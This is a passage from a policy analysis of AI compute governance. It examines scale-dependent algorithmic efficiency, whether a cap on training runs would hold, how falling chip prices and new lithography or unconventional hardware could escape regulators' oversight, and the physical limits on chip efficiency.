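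gain = (k₁ ÷ k₂)^(1/α₂) × C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If α₁ and α₂ are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If α₂ is larger, the gain grows with C as long as the power laws hold.

A method whose advantage grows with scale can look like a series of new inventions. If developers adopted method B at 10^20 FLOP and then made their runs ten times larger every year, their advantage over the old method would double every year without any further invention. Most estimates of the yearly fall in required compute do not separate this effect from new inventions. In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted, for example, all progress is assigned to the term b, which raises the scores of large and small models equally. They recognise that better methods might instead raise k, the benefit of extra compute, but leave that to future work.

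### A gain of 6 in small runs and thousands in large ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace past efficiency gains to particular inventions. They started from an older estimate that efficiency grew about threefold a year, which compounds to 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues began with a very small Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all of today's language models. It had 3.6 million parameters. They swapped its components for older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps made little difference, and even the most important components saved less than half the compute. When they reverted four components together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, rather than the 3.43 times expected from multiplying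 the separate effects.

They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design before it, which reads a text one word at a time. They trained both at eight sizes, none above 29 million parameters. To match a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed about 6.3 times as much compute. At a lower loss, it needed 26 times as much. Epoch AI places this second result at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, while Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 analysis, gives 28 times at about 10^17. Either way, the Transformer is a scale-dependent improvement on the LSTM.

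Gundlach and colleagues identified one other change whose benefit depends on scale. Until 2022, developers followed a rule that made their models too large for the amount of training data. Chinchilla scaling corrected this by increasing model size and data in equal proportion. The researchers calculated, rather than measured in experiments, that the correction makes little difference in some small runs but cuts the compute needed nearly tenfold at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

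Extending the trends to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2025, gives a total efficiency gain of 21,400 times over the LSTM. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 846 and Chinchilla scaling for nearly 10, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else they counted. For 2023, their total gain is 6,930, about a third of the 22,000 they set out to explain.

The exact totals are not very reliable because they are extrapolated so far beyond the experiments. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than a million, and small changes in the slope greatly change the result. On logarithmic axes, a straight line through a gain of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 reaches about 18,000 at 2 × 10^23. If the upper point is instead 28 at 10^17, the figure Forethought gives, the line reaches only about 3,000. The comparison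 may also overstate the Transformer's advantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap.

Other evidence suggests that they are right about the direction. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, use the original Transformer paper's translation results to estimate that the design cut compute needs 20- to 50-fold, in runs far larger than Gundlach's. They also trained language models with 50 million and 110 million parameters, using two techniques that help large models handle long texts. Both techniques made the smaller model less efficient, with gains of 0.52 and 0.67, where 1 means no change. In the larger model they made little difference, with gains of 0.96 and 0.93.

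### Would a cap slow its own erosion?

Forethought, a research organisation, draws a policy conclusion from Gundlach's figures. As compute actually grew between 2017 and 2025, the efficiency gain was about 21,400-fold. If every run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, Forethought calculates, the gain would have been about 155-fold. Over eight years, that is 3.5-fold a year with growing compute and 1.9-fold without. Most of the 155 also comes from the switch to the Transformer, which can happen only once. (In one passage Gundlach and colleagues give a gain of only 20 at 10^18 FLOP, but this is less than they measured in much smaller runs, so Forethought's number is more plausible.)

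Forethought infers that a hard cap on training runs would hold up better than people have assumed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, allows for a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. If much of that fall came from making runs larger, a cap would stop that part of it. If a capability needs a hundred times more compute than the cap allows, the cap would keep it out of reach for under four years if the compute needed fell 3.5-fold a year, and for about seven years if it fell 1.9-fold a year.

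Gundlach's figures may even understate how much depends on scale. They include a gain of 2 at any scale from the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each word. Forethought cites two later papers that estimate gains of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and 20 at 10^20. The two estimates are inconsistent, but in both papers the gain grows with compute.

A cap could also make new methods harder to find. At 10^15 FLOP the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was only about sixfold, and some methods make small models worse before they make large ones better. A researcher who could never run the larger experiment might abandon such a method. Conversely, Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would beat the LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold with today's compute, so someone would almost certainly notice.

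But holding compute constant at 10^18 FLOP is misleading, because the draft treaty would ban training only above 10^24 FLOP, a million times higher. That limit also exceeds the 2 × 10^23 FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate their gain of 21,400. Developers working just under it would therefore keep all the gains that the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling have brought so far, but the cap would stop those gains from growing. If someone invented a design that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, developers at 10^24 FLOP could get a gain in the hundreds or thousands at once. So a cap might slow the steady part of progress but fail suddenly after one breakthrough.

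Researchers would also adapt to a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have favoured methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. Under a lasting cap, they might look for methods that work better in small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody has tested this across a whole industry, so the past record is a weak guide to how much they would find.

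Sanderson and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Forethought's. They argue that restrictions on hardware cannot stop progress, because some improvements work at any scale. Three such improvements produced a combined gain of 3.5 in their smaller model. This shows that useful scale-independent methods exist, but the gain fell to 1.8 in the larger model, and every serious developer already uses these methods or similar ones. Their other main example, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so it is not evidence about small runs.

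### Data, distillation and post-training

Forethought's calculation is about pre-training loss, but regulators care about what the finished model can do. Better data, distillation and post-training all make models more capable, and a cap might do little to slow these improvements.

The best experiment on data is in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. It used a published training recipe and a public data set to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations with at most 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At that scale, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains overlap, so changing both gave about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold expected from multiplying them.

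Efficiency improves in small runs when compute stays fixed, though more slowly than most industry-wide estimates suggest. The rate is close to the 1.6-fold yearly gain from the GPT-2 speedrun. It excludes gains from expert-written exercises, synthetic data and post-training.

Better data may even help small runs more than large ones. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits from carefully selected text, while a large model can also make use of mediocre text and requires more text overall. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports evidence of this. On one web data set, small runs did best when they kept only the top 3% of the text, but the best share rose with compute and would reach about 10% at 10^23 FLOP. On another data set it would reach 30%. If this pattern is general, a cap on compute would not reduce the gains from filtering.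 Those gains cannot continue forever, though, because most public data sets are different selections from the same crawl of the web.

Distillation also suits small developers, but only while there are stronger models to copy. If everyone obeyed a ban, new models would eventually catch up with the existing ones, and distillation would no longer be a source of progress.

For post-training, nobody has measured how the efficiency gain changes with scale, but there are reasons to expect it to grow. Reinforcement learning strengthens a model's successes, so a model that almost never succeeds learns little from it. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally learned mathematics more efficiently. The advantage levelled off near the top of that range, where a model with 32 billion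 parameters at first did better than one with 72 billion on the same compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that training methods differ in the highest performance they can reach, however much compute they use.

These results concern the size of the model, but a developer does not have to pre-train a large model if someone else has published the weights of one. The reinforcement learning can take fairly little compute. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, it took 3.75% as much compute as the pre-training. So even if post-training works only on large models, a limit on new training runs may not prevent it.

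Epoch AI's Ho gives another reason to doubt that scale explains everything. In early 2026, Ho noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely cause. Gundlach's account also explains a gain of only about 2.2-fold a year up to 2023, while Ho guesses that the gain across all kinds of training is tenfold a year. If that guess is right, something else must explain the difference.

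A cap would probably slow the fall in the compute needed for a given capability, but nobody can yet estimate well by how much. Planning for a threefold fall each year instead of a tenfold one would already make a generous allowance for the cap's effect.

### Who reaches a dangerous capability first

Efficiency gains also affect the order in which developers reach a new capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability as it gets cheaper. The performance effect is that a developer who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model each year. Cheaper hardware produces both effects too, so Pilz and colleagues measure efficiency per dollar rather than per FLOP.

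One model divides AI developers into large investors who push the frontier forward, companies that spend substantial amounts but do not try to lead, and individuals or academics with little compute. All three groups benefit from the same efficiency gains. Capabilities spread, but the large investors stay ahead because they reach each new capability first and have usually moved on to something better by the time a smaller company matches them.

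The model assumes that everyone gets equal efficiency gains. If gains are larger in larger training runs, the leaders pull further ahead, which is why Gundlach and colleagues expect new designs to increase the inequality between developers. A wider gap helps a reporting rule like the EU's or California's, because the developers most likely to reach a dangerous capability first already have to report.

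The leaders' head start gives everyone else time to prepare. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a leader's discovery and its spread to poorer groups a "critical period". During this period, the leader can warn governments, and defenders can use the stronger model. A company with the best model might find and fix software vulnerabilities before anyone with a weaker one could exploit them.

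A ban on large training runs would remove most of this head start. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, the requirement falls threefold a year, and all developers have the same methods and obey the law. The table shows when each developer could first reach the capability.

| Largest run the developer can afford | Without a ban | With a ban above 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Now | 4.2 years |
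| 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 10^22 FLOP | 8.4 years | 8.4 years |

The ban prevents anyone from reaching the capability for more than four years, or longer if it also slows efficiency gains. After that, everyone who can afford 10^24 FLOP reaches it at about the same time. Without the ban, the developer with 10^24 FLOP would still wait 4.2 years, but governments would spend those years studying the capability in someone else's model. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar result in markets where performance reaches a ceiling. Once the best handwriting recognition was more than 99% accurate, leaders gained little from further progress and smaller competitors caught up.

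The last row of the table shows that a ban does not remove the whole lead. Developers who train just below the limit, under inspection, would still be years ahead of a small group with a hundredth of their compute. If inspectors tested these developers' models, they could get early warning of dangerous capabilities. But a developer who broke the ban and trained with 10^25 FLOP would reach those capabilities in 2.1 years, before anyone who obeyed it, and would have good reason to hide them.

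The lost head start matters most for misuse that a stronger model can help to prevent, such as many cyberattacks. It matters less in biology, where Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one helped to design. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can also reply that a head start is worthless if the leader cannot control its own model. Pilz and colleagues accept that such a model would be hard to use for defence, but point out that if the leaders recognised the danger and refrained, better efficiency would still bring the same model within reach of less careful developers.

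Some defence would still be possible under a ban. Defenders could keep running the strongest existing models, and governments and large companies would have far more compute for inference than a small group. Pilz and colleagues expect that running many more copies can give defenders a substantial advantage even when their models are hardly better than the attacker's.

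## Could a hardware breakthrough put large amounts of compute out of regulators' sight?

A hardware breakthrough is unlikely to put large amounts of compute out of regulators' sight before about 2030. New ways of making chips are years from volume production, and nobody appears to have trained a large AI model on unconventional hardware. Ordinary falls in the price of compute are a more certain problem, because they happen in most years and multiply the gains from better algorithms.

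### How fast chips get cheaper

The computing speed that a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculated this from sales of 24 types of AI chip. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the combined peak speed of the chips sold by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives 49%.

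An older and longer series, in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, gives a slightly lower rate. The performance per dollar of the graphics processors (GPUs) used for machine learning doubled every 2.07 years, or grew about 40% a year. That is within the newer estimate's confidence interval, so the two estimates are compatible.

Neither rate is steady. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A regulator who extrapolated from the first 18 months would have badly underestimated the improvement over the following 18 months.

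Prices also include a lot of profit. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought 2.3 times as much speed as a dollar spent on an H100. A dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much, partly because Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not what an outside customer would pay. A state that could make equally good chips at cost would therefore get about 2.5 times as much speed per dollar as a buyer of GB300s. Even without a breakthrough, that gain would equal more than two years of improvement at the normal rate.

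The sales data stop at the end of 2025, so they leave out the 2026 memory shortage, which was caused by demand from AI data centres. The market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available capacity, and it expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, as Android Authority reported in December. AI chips also need a lot of memory, so their performance per dollar may well have grown more slowly this year. That would help regulators for a while, because small groups have to compete for scarce parts with the richest companies in the world. But manufacturers respond to high prices by building factories, so regulators would be rash to count on the shortage lasting.

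Suppose the chips for a training run cost $100 million today, and regulators would start to worry about small groups once they cost $1 million. If algorithms reduce the compute needed threefold a year, which is close to the estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and chip prices stay the same, this hundredfold fall takes 4.2 years, as before. If chips also improve by 49% a year, it takes

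ln(100) ÷ ln(3 × 1.49) ≈ 3.1 years.

A sudden tenfold fall in chip prices would equal about 5.8 years of the hardware trend (ln(10) ÷ ln(1.49)). In the table, this fall happens at the start and both trends continue afterwards.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Algorithms alone | With the hardware trend | With the trend and a sudden tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 9.8 years | 5.3 years | 2.7 years |
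| 3× | 4.2 years | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |

Hardware matters most if algorithms improve slowly. The ordinary hardware trend nearly halves the wait at the lowest rate of algorithmic improvement and shortens it by about four months at the highest.

The trend would also let many more people afford an unregistered cluster. The 16 H100-equivalents that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows outside monitored facilities cost about $500,000 in 2025. If performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, the same computing power would cost about $68,000 in 2030. The treaty's inspectors would then have to worry about someone buying several such clusters and connecting them.

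### Why so few factories make advanced chips

Chipmakers build chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the material below or fill it with another material. Light with a shorter wavelength can print smaller features, and smaller transistors allow a chip to do more computing with the same area and power. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres in the best of them. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

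EUV light is hard to produce and control. ASML, the only maker of commercial EUV machines, fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, which creates a plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The plasma emits EUV light, which most materials absorb, so the machine has to steer it through a vacuum with mirrors instead of ordinary lenses. The mirrors, supplied by the German company Zeiss, are made of up to 100 extremely thin layers of silicon and molybdenum. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, as saying that even ASML could not build its machines without Zeiss.

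The standard EUV machine costs around $235 million and the newest type around $380 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm class chipmaking with particle accelerators*. A machine is a good investment for a chipmaker that can keep it busy. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, estimate that one machine can produce more than $650 million worth of finished wafers a year, though the chipmaker has many other costs. A newcomer must buy many of these machines, and it must get thousands of other process steps working before it can sell anything.

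The difficulty of lithography keeps the number of chip factories small enough for regulators to watch. A cheaper and simpler lithography machine could lead to more factories than regulators can watch, even if it had little effect on the price of a chip.

### X-ray lithography

The best-known attempt at such a machine comes from Substrate, a San Francisco start-up. In October 2025 it announced that it had raised $100 million to develop lithography with X-rays from a particle accelerator. Substrate wants to cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from an estimated $100,000 to below $10,000 by the end of the decade (van Gerven, 2025, *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC*).

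Substrate's promised tenfold saving is measured against $100,000 a wafer, its own projection of the cost around 2030 if the industry continues as it is. Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis modelled a somewhat older manufacturing process, with the most favourable assumptions about Substrate's machine, and found a saving of 25%. They call that a massive advantage for a chipmaker. Even if chipmakers passed all of it on to buyers, it would equal about nine months of the ordinary hardware trend.

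If a wafer cost $10,000 instead of $100,000, the price of an AI chip would probably fall by only about 6%, because the wafer is a small part of that price. One wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, so the wafer cost per chip would fall from about $1,700 to about $170, before allowing for defects. The H100 sold for about $26,000 in 2025, and the rest of that price covers memory, packaging, design and, above all, profit. For prices to fall further, a new factory would have to make enough chips, and sell them to enough competing designers, to force down Nvidia's profits.

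Substrate has published some evidence that its machine can print. Its images show lines 12 nanometres wide and closely spaced contact holes, at a resolution that otherwise requires ASML's newest machines. Patel and colleagues report that outside contacts consider the machine genuine, and that Substrate has exposed wafers with help from US national laboratories. SemiAnalysis has worked with Substrate since 2022, but says the staff who wrote the technical analysis had no access to confidential information. heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* notes that the company has not disclosed its wavelength or given a concrete timeline.

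The published results still fall short of a production process. The 12-nanometre lines had 24-nanometre gaps, so the pattern repeated every 36 nanometres, while the coming generations of chips need one that repeats about every 20 to 22. Each layer must also line up with the layer underneath. Substrate claims an alignment error of at most 1.6 nanometres, while Patel and colleagues would want 1.0 to 1.2, and ASML achieves about 0.9.

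Using X-rays also creates physical problems. Light with a shorter wavelength carries more energy per photon, so the same dose contains fewer photons. With fewer photons, random variation has a larger effect, and some features merge with their neighbours or fail to print. X-rays also knock electrons loose in the coating, which blurs the pattern, and they can pass through the coating and damage transistors below. These problems don't rule the method out, but Substrate would have to solve them all at once, at high speed and on every wafer.

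In *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, the veteran industry analyst Hutcheson (2025) is more sceptical, and points out that X-ray lithography is an old idea. IBM demonstrated a very similar method in the early 1990s, but the industry chose EUV because it avoided the practical problems of X-ray lithography. In Hutcheson's view, Substrate has developed part of one process step among thousands. Chipmakers have already chosen their equipment for the next few years, and their next opportunity to adopt something new is in 2030. To be ready by then, Substrate would have needed to be shipping early production machines in 2025.

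Even the optimists don't expect Substrate to reach volume production before late 2029. Patel and colleagues allow two years to develop the manufacturing process, one for customers to design chips and one to increase production. A later report, 莊's *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影、技術成本僅High-NA EUV十分之一*, cites experts who expect Substrate to need at least five more years, partly because it must develop new coatings, masks and optical materials.

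A second American start-up, Inversion Semiconductor, is further behind. It plans to use a powerful laser to turn gas into plasma, in which electrons would swing rapidly back and forth and give off light close to X-rays in wavelength. 凤凰网's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026) reports that the company hopes to make chips 15 times faster than ASML's machines can. So far it has a few hundred thousand dollars of early investment and a share of a $750,000 government award. Its laser is about 30 metres long, and the company admits even a test machine is years away.

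If Substrate succeeds, regulators would at first have only one more manufacturer to watch, because the company intends to keep its machines and make chips in its own American factories. Oversight would become harder if it sold the machines or someone copied them. Patel and colleagues expect the design to attract spies and imitators, and they put the machine's cost at around $40 million, about a tenth of the price of ASML's newest machine. Many more companies and governments could afford that. However, a copied machine would still need a whole chip factory around it, which would be hard to hide.

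### A separate Chinese supply chain

China's efforts matter more for a treaty because they could give it a supply of advanced chips that doesn't depend on any foreign company. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. But in December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's technology, using parts from older ASML machines. At the time of the report, the prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

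Since then, the news has been about single components. In autumn 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a light source with an output of more than 15 watts, but did not switch it on. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the company probably measured this at the plasma, before the mirrors absorb much of the light, so the useful output would be considerably lower. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts. ASML and its supplier Cymer took about six years to get from 11 watts to between 125 and 150. Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November for its own light source. *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reports that the prototype is good enough for inspecting chips and testing coatings, but far from a lithography machine.

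China is also behind in the older technology. Its toolmakers can produce about five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). A UBS analyst likened the country's lithography to where ASML's was in 2004, Tom's Hardware reported in September in *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. The experts in The Tribune's report doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years, and suspect that some of the announcements are meant to attract funding or persuade Washington that export controls are pointless.

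These experts and Reuters' sources may be talking about different milestones. A first working chip by 2030 seems plausible, since Chinese engineers know that the method works and have ASML's machines to copy. Building a machine that runs reliably all day in a factory is much harder. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019, and China would have to move more than three times as fast to do it by 2030.

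However, a separate supply chain does not depend entirely on EUV, because Chinese factories already make AI chips with DUV machines, at higher cost and with worse performance. If China joined a treaty, inspectors could count chips at those factories as they would in Taiwan. If it stayed out, or declared only some of its factories, other governments would lose the production records they now use to estimate how many AI chips exist. A Chinese EUV machine would leave even more compute uncounted, because each undeclared factory could then produce more.

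### Hardware that FLOP measures badly

A different kind of breakthrough would change how chips compute without changing the factories that make them. Ordinary AI chips spend much of their energy moving numbers between memory and the circuits that multiply them. Several experimental designs avoid this by computing inside the memory, with light, or with random electrical noise. Some do no arithmetic that an inspector could count in FLOP.

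Training is harder than inference for nearly all of these designs. A finished model still works when its weights are rounded quite coarsely. But each training step changes the weights only slightly, and a chip that rounds too coarsely or is too noisy loses those changes. Training also needs much more memory, because the system has to store both the weights and the recent corrections to each one.

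**Neuromorphic chips** imitate some features of the brain. They put memory and computation in the same place, and in the purest designs, artificial neurons send each other brief pulses, called spikes, only when something relevant happens. A neuron that receives no input does almost no work. In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue that compute limits can't be applied to such chips, because they can perform tasks with very few FLOP and their energy use depends on the number of spikes. They add that some neuromorphic chips keep changing their own weights while in use, so training never ends and there is no final total to compare with a limit.

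Their largest example only weakly supports the argument. IBM's NorthPole ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 cards in one server. But its designers borrowed only the idea of keeping memory next to the arithmetic. The chip uses no spikes, and it performs ordinary multiplications on 4-bit whole numbers, which an inspector could count easily. It also runs only models trained elsewhere.

NorthPole is poorly suited to training large models because each card has only 192 megabytes of memory on the chip. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 3 billion parameters would need 48 gigabytes, or 250 cards, before storing any intermediate results. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need about 56,000 cards. Chips that do use spikes are also hard to train on. The standard method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error,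 but a spike either happens or doesn't, so its response to a small change isn't smooth. Researchers have found ways around this, but nobody has used them to train a leading language model on neuromorphic hardware.

**Photonic chips** represent numbers as the strength or phase of light. Optical components multiply the numbers as the light passes through, and detectors add up the results. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed et al., 2025) describes one of the most capable, a processor from the American company Lightmatter. The processor ran an image classifier, a small language model called BERT and a program that plays Atari games, with accuracy close to that of electronic chips. It performed 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts. In operations per second, 15 of these processors would equal one H100.

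It was also less efficient than the chip it is supposed to replace. It performed about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt, while Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives up to 1.4 trillion for the H100. Light does the multiplication with almost no energy, but electronic circuits still have to store the weights, convert every number into light and back, and do every step other than multiplication. Training would require higher precision, which makes the conversion use more energy.

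**Analog in-memory chips** store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and apply the inputs as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up where the wires meet, so a grid of cells performs thousands of multiplications and additions in one step. In 2023, Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM ran a speech recognition model with 45 million weights across five such chips. In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel and colleagues prepared language models with up to 3.8 billion parameters to tolerate the errors of analog hardware, but tested them by simulating the noise on ordinary computers. The conductances drift over time and are hard to set exactly. This is a minor problem for inference, when the chip writes the weights once, but a much worse one for training, which has to rewrite them many thousands of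 times.

**Thermodynamic chips** use noise that other chips try to suppress. Their circuits fluctuate at random, and the designer connects them so that some patterns of fluctuation are more likely than others. Reading the circuits gives a random sample from a chosen probability distribution, which is useful because many AI models work by sampling. *Thermodynamic computing system for AI applications* (Melanson et al., 2025) describes a device with eight connected cells, built at the start-up Normal Computing, that drew random samples and inverted small matrices. Jelinčič and colleagues at another start-up, Extropic, estimated from simulations in 2025 that a full-sized chip could generate small pictures of clothing with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU would use. Generating these pictures is among the easiest tests in machine learning. Developers would also have to redesign their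 models to suit the hardware, and nobody knows whether such models could match today's language models at any size.

Whether the rules would cover any of these depends partly on how they measure compute. The EU counts floating-point operations, while California's law also counts whole-number operations. The draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent by the speed of 16-bit arithmetic.

| Hardware | Would a FLOP limit cover it? | Would an H100-equivalent limit cover it? |
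|---|---|---|
| NorthPole and similar digital chips | Yes in California; doubtful in the EU, because the chip uses whole numbers | Yes, after converting between number formats |
| Spiking neuromorphic chips | Only if the regulator treats each spike as an operation | Poorly, because speed depends on how often neurons fire |
| Photonic chips | Yes, if multiplication by light counts as an operation | Yes, from measured speed |
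| Analog in-memory chips | Yes, if multiplication by current counts as an operation | Yes, from measured speed, though the arithmetic is less precise |
| Thermodynamic chips | No, because there is no obvious operation to count | No, without a new unit |

Kashif and colleagues are therefore right that the rules have a gap, but so far it is mostly in the wording. For photonic and analog chips, an inspector can work out the number of multiplications from the size of the model. Only spiking and thermodynamic chips would need a different measure, and they are the furthest from being able to train a dangerous model.

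Ordinary processors could also escape attention, since nobody registers them as AI hardware. In 2019 researchers at Rice University trained a network for product recommendations 3.5 times faster on a 44-core general-purpose processor than on a leading Nvidia chip of the time. Their software predicted which small part of the network would respond to each input and skipped the rest. If this worked for large language models, existing supercomputers and second-hand servers would become a large, uncounted supply of compute. But the method needs networks in which few units respond at a time, and few AI developers have adopted it since, which suggests that it doesn't work generally.

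### How far physics allows hardware to improve

Chips could become much more efficient before reaching the limits set by physics. The best-known limit is the Landauer bound, the least energy a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information. It equals k × T × ln(2), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

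An H100 at 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP. If one FLOP involves erasing about 1,000 bits, which is a rough guess, the bound is 2.9 × 10^-18 joules per FLOP, and the H100 uses about 250,000 times more. Rahman finds that leading AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, they would reach the bound in about 37 years. The bound might not be final even then, because it applies only to erasing information, and a computer can in principle do most of its work without erasing any.

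Conventional chips will probably stop improving well before that. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that chips with the present kind of transistor and wiring could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than they were then. At an improvement of 40% a year, that would take about 16 years. Going further would require something like the unfamiliar designs above.

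The human brain shows that the laws of physics allow a capable mind to run on very little power. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, while one H100 chip draws up to 700. In its first 20 years, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which is what a single H100 uses in seven months at full power. But brains learn differently from AI models, and how much computation a brain does is disputed, so the comparison does not show how to build a better chip or how long that would take.

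More efficient chips would also make a data centre harder to notice. The 3,250 H100s needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days draw about 2.3 megawatts, not counting cooling. Chips 200 times more efficient would need about 11 kilowatts for the same work, roughly what a home electric car charger supplies.

### How much warning regulators would get

Regulators would probably have years of warning before any breakthrough that depends on new manufacturing. Hutcheson first became involved with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in 1988, and it took 29 years to replace older lithography in the most advanced factories. A new technology could arrive faster, since the industry had to invent nearly everything for EUV and could wait while deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography kept improving. But even Patel and colleagues' best case for Substrate takes four years to go from a working demonstration to volume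 production, a pace they describe as ludicrously fast by industry standards.

A new chip design that existing factories can make could arrive much faster. Blackwell chips went from about 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 to 60% two quarters later, according to Epoch AI's sales figures. An AI chip designed for TSMC's current production lines and ten times better than its competitors could spread at a similar pace. Regulators should take this kind of hardware surprise most seriously, although it is also the easiest to see coming if they have access to the manufacturer. TSMC would know about the order months before the first chip left the factory, and inspectors could already be watching the production line.

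Regulators can rely much less on warning when a government wants to hide its work. The Shenzhen project gave its recruits false names and identity cards, and its prototype had been working for most of a year before Reuters revealed it. The report still came years before the machine was likely to make chips in any quantity, and intelligence services may have known earlier.

All these timescales come from a period when people did nearly all the engineering. AI could shorten the research, and some of the remaining problems, such as designing better coatings or correcting errors in a pattern, look like work it is good at. It would do less to speed up physical steps such as making Zeiss's mirrors, which takes months, and building the factory.

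## Could dangerous AI be trained with very little compute?

Nobody knows how to train dangerous AI with a handful of chips, but the human brain suggests that it may be possible. A brain probably does less computation in 30 years than OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and people can do science, run companies and fight wars. If someone found a way for machines to learn with as little computation, a dangerous training run could stay below every compute limit that anyone has proposed. Such a discovery could come suddenly, unlike the gradual fall in the compute that today's methods need.

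### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of AI will, using very little compute.

Byrnes regards the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a single general learning method that starts out knowing almost nothing. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Evolution had little time to change the brain after humans and chimpanzees separated, and it never selected for skill at physics or rocket building, yet people learned both. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit in the genome, which is small. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that a computer could also use.

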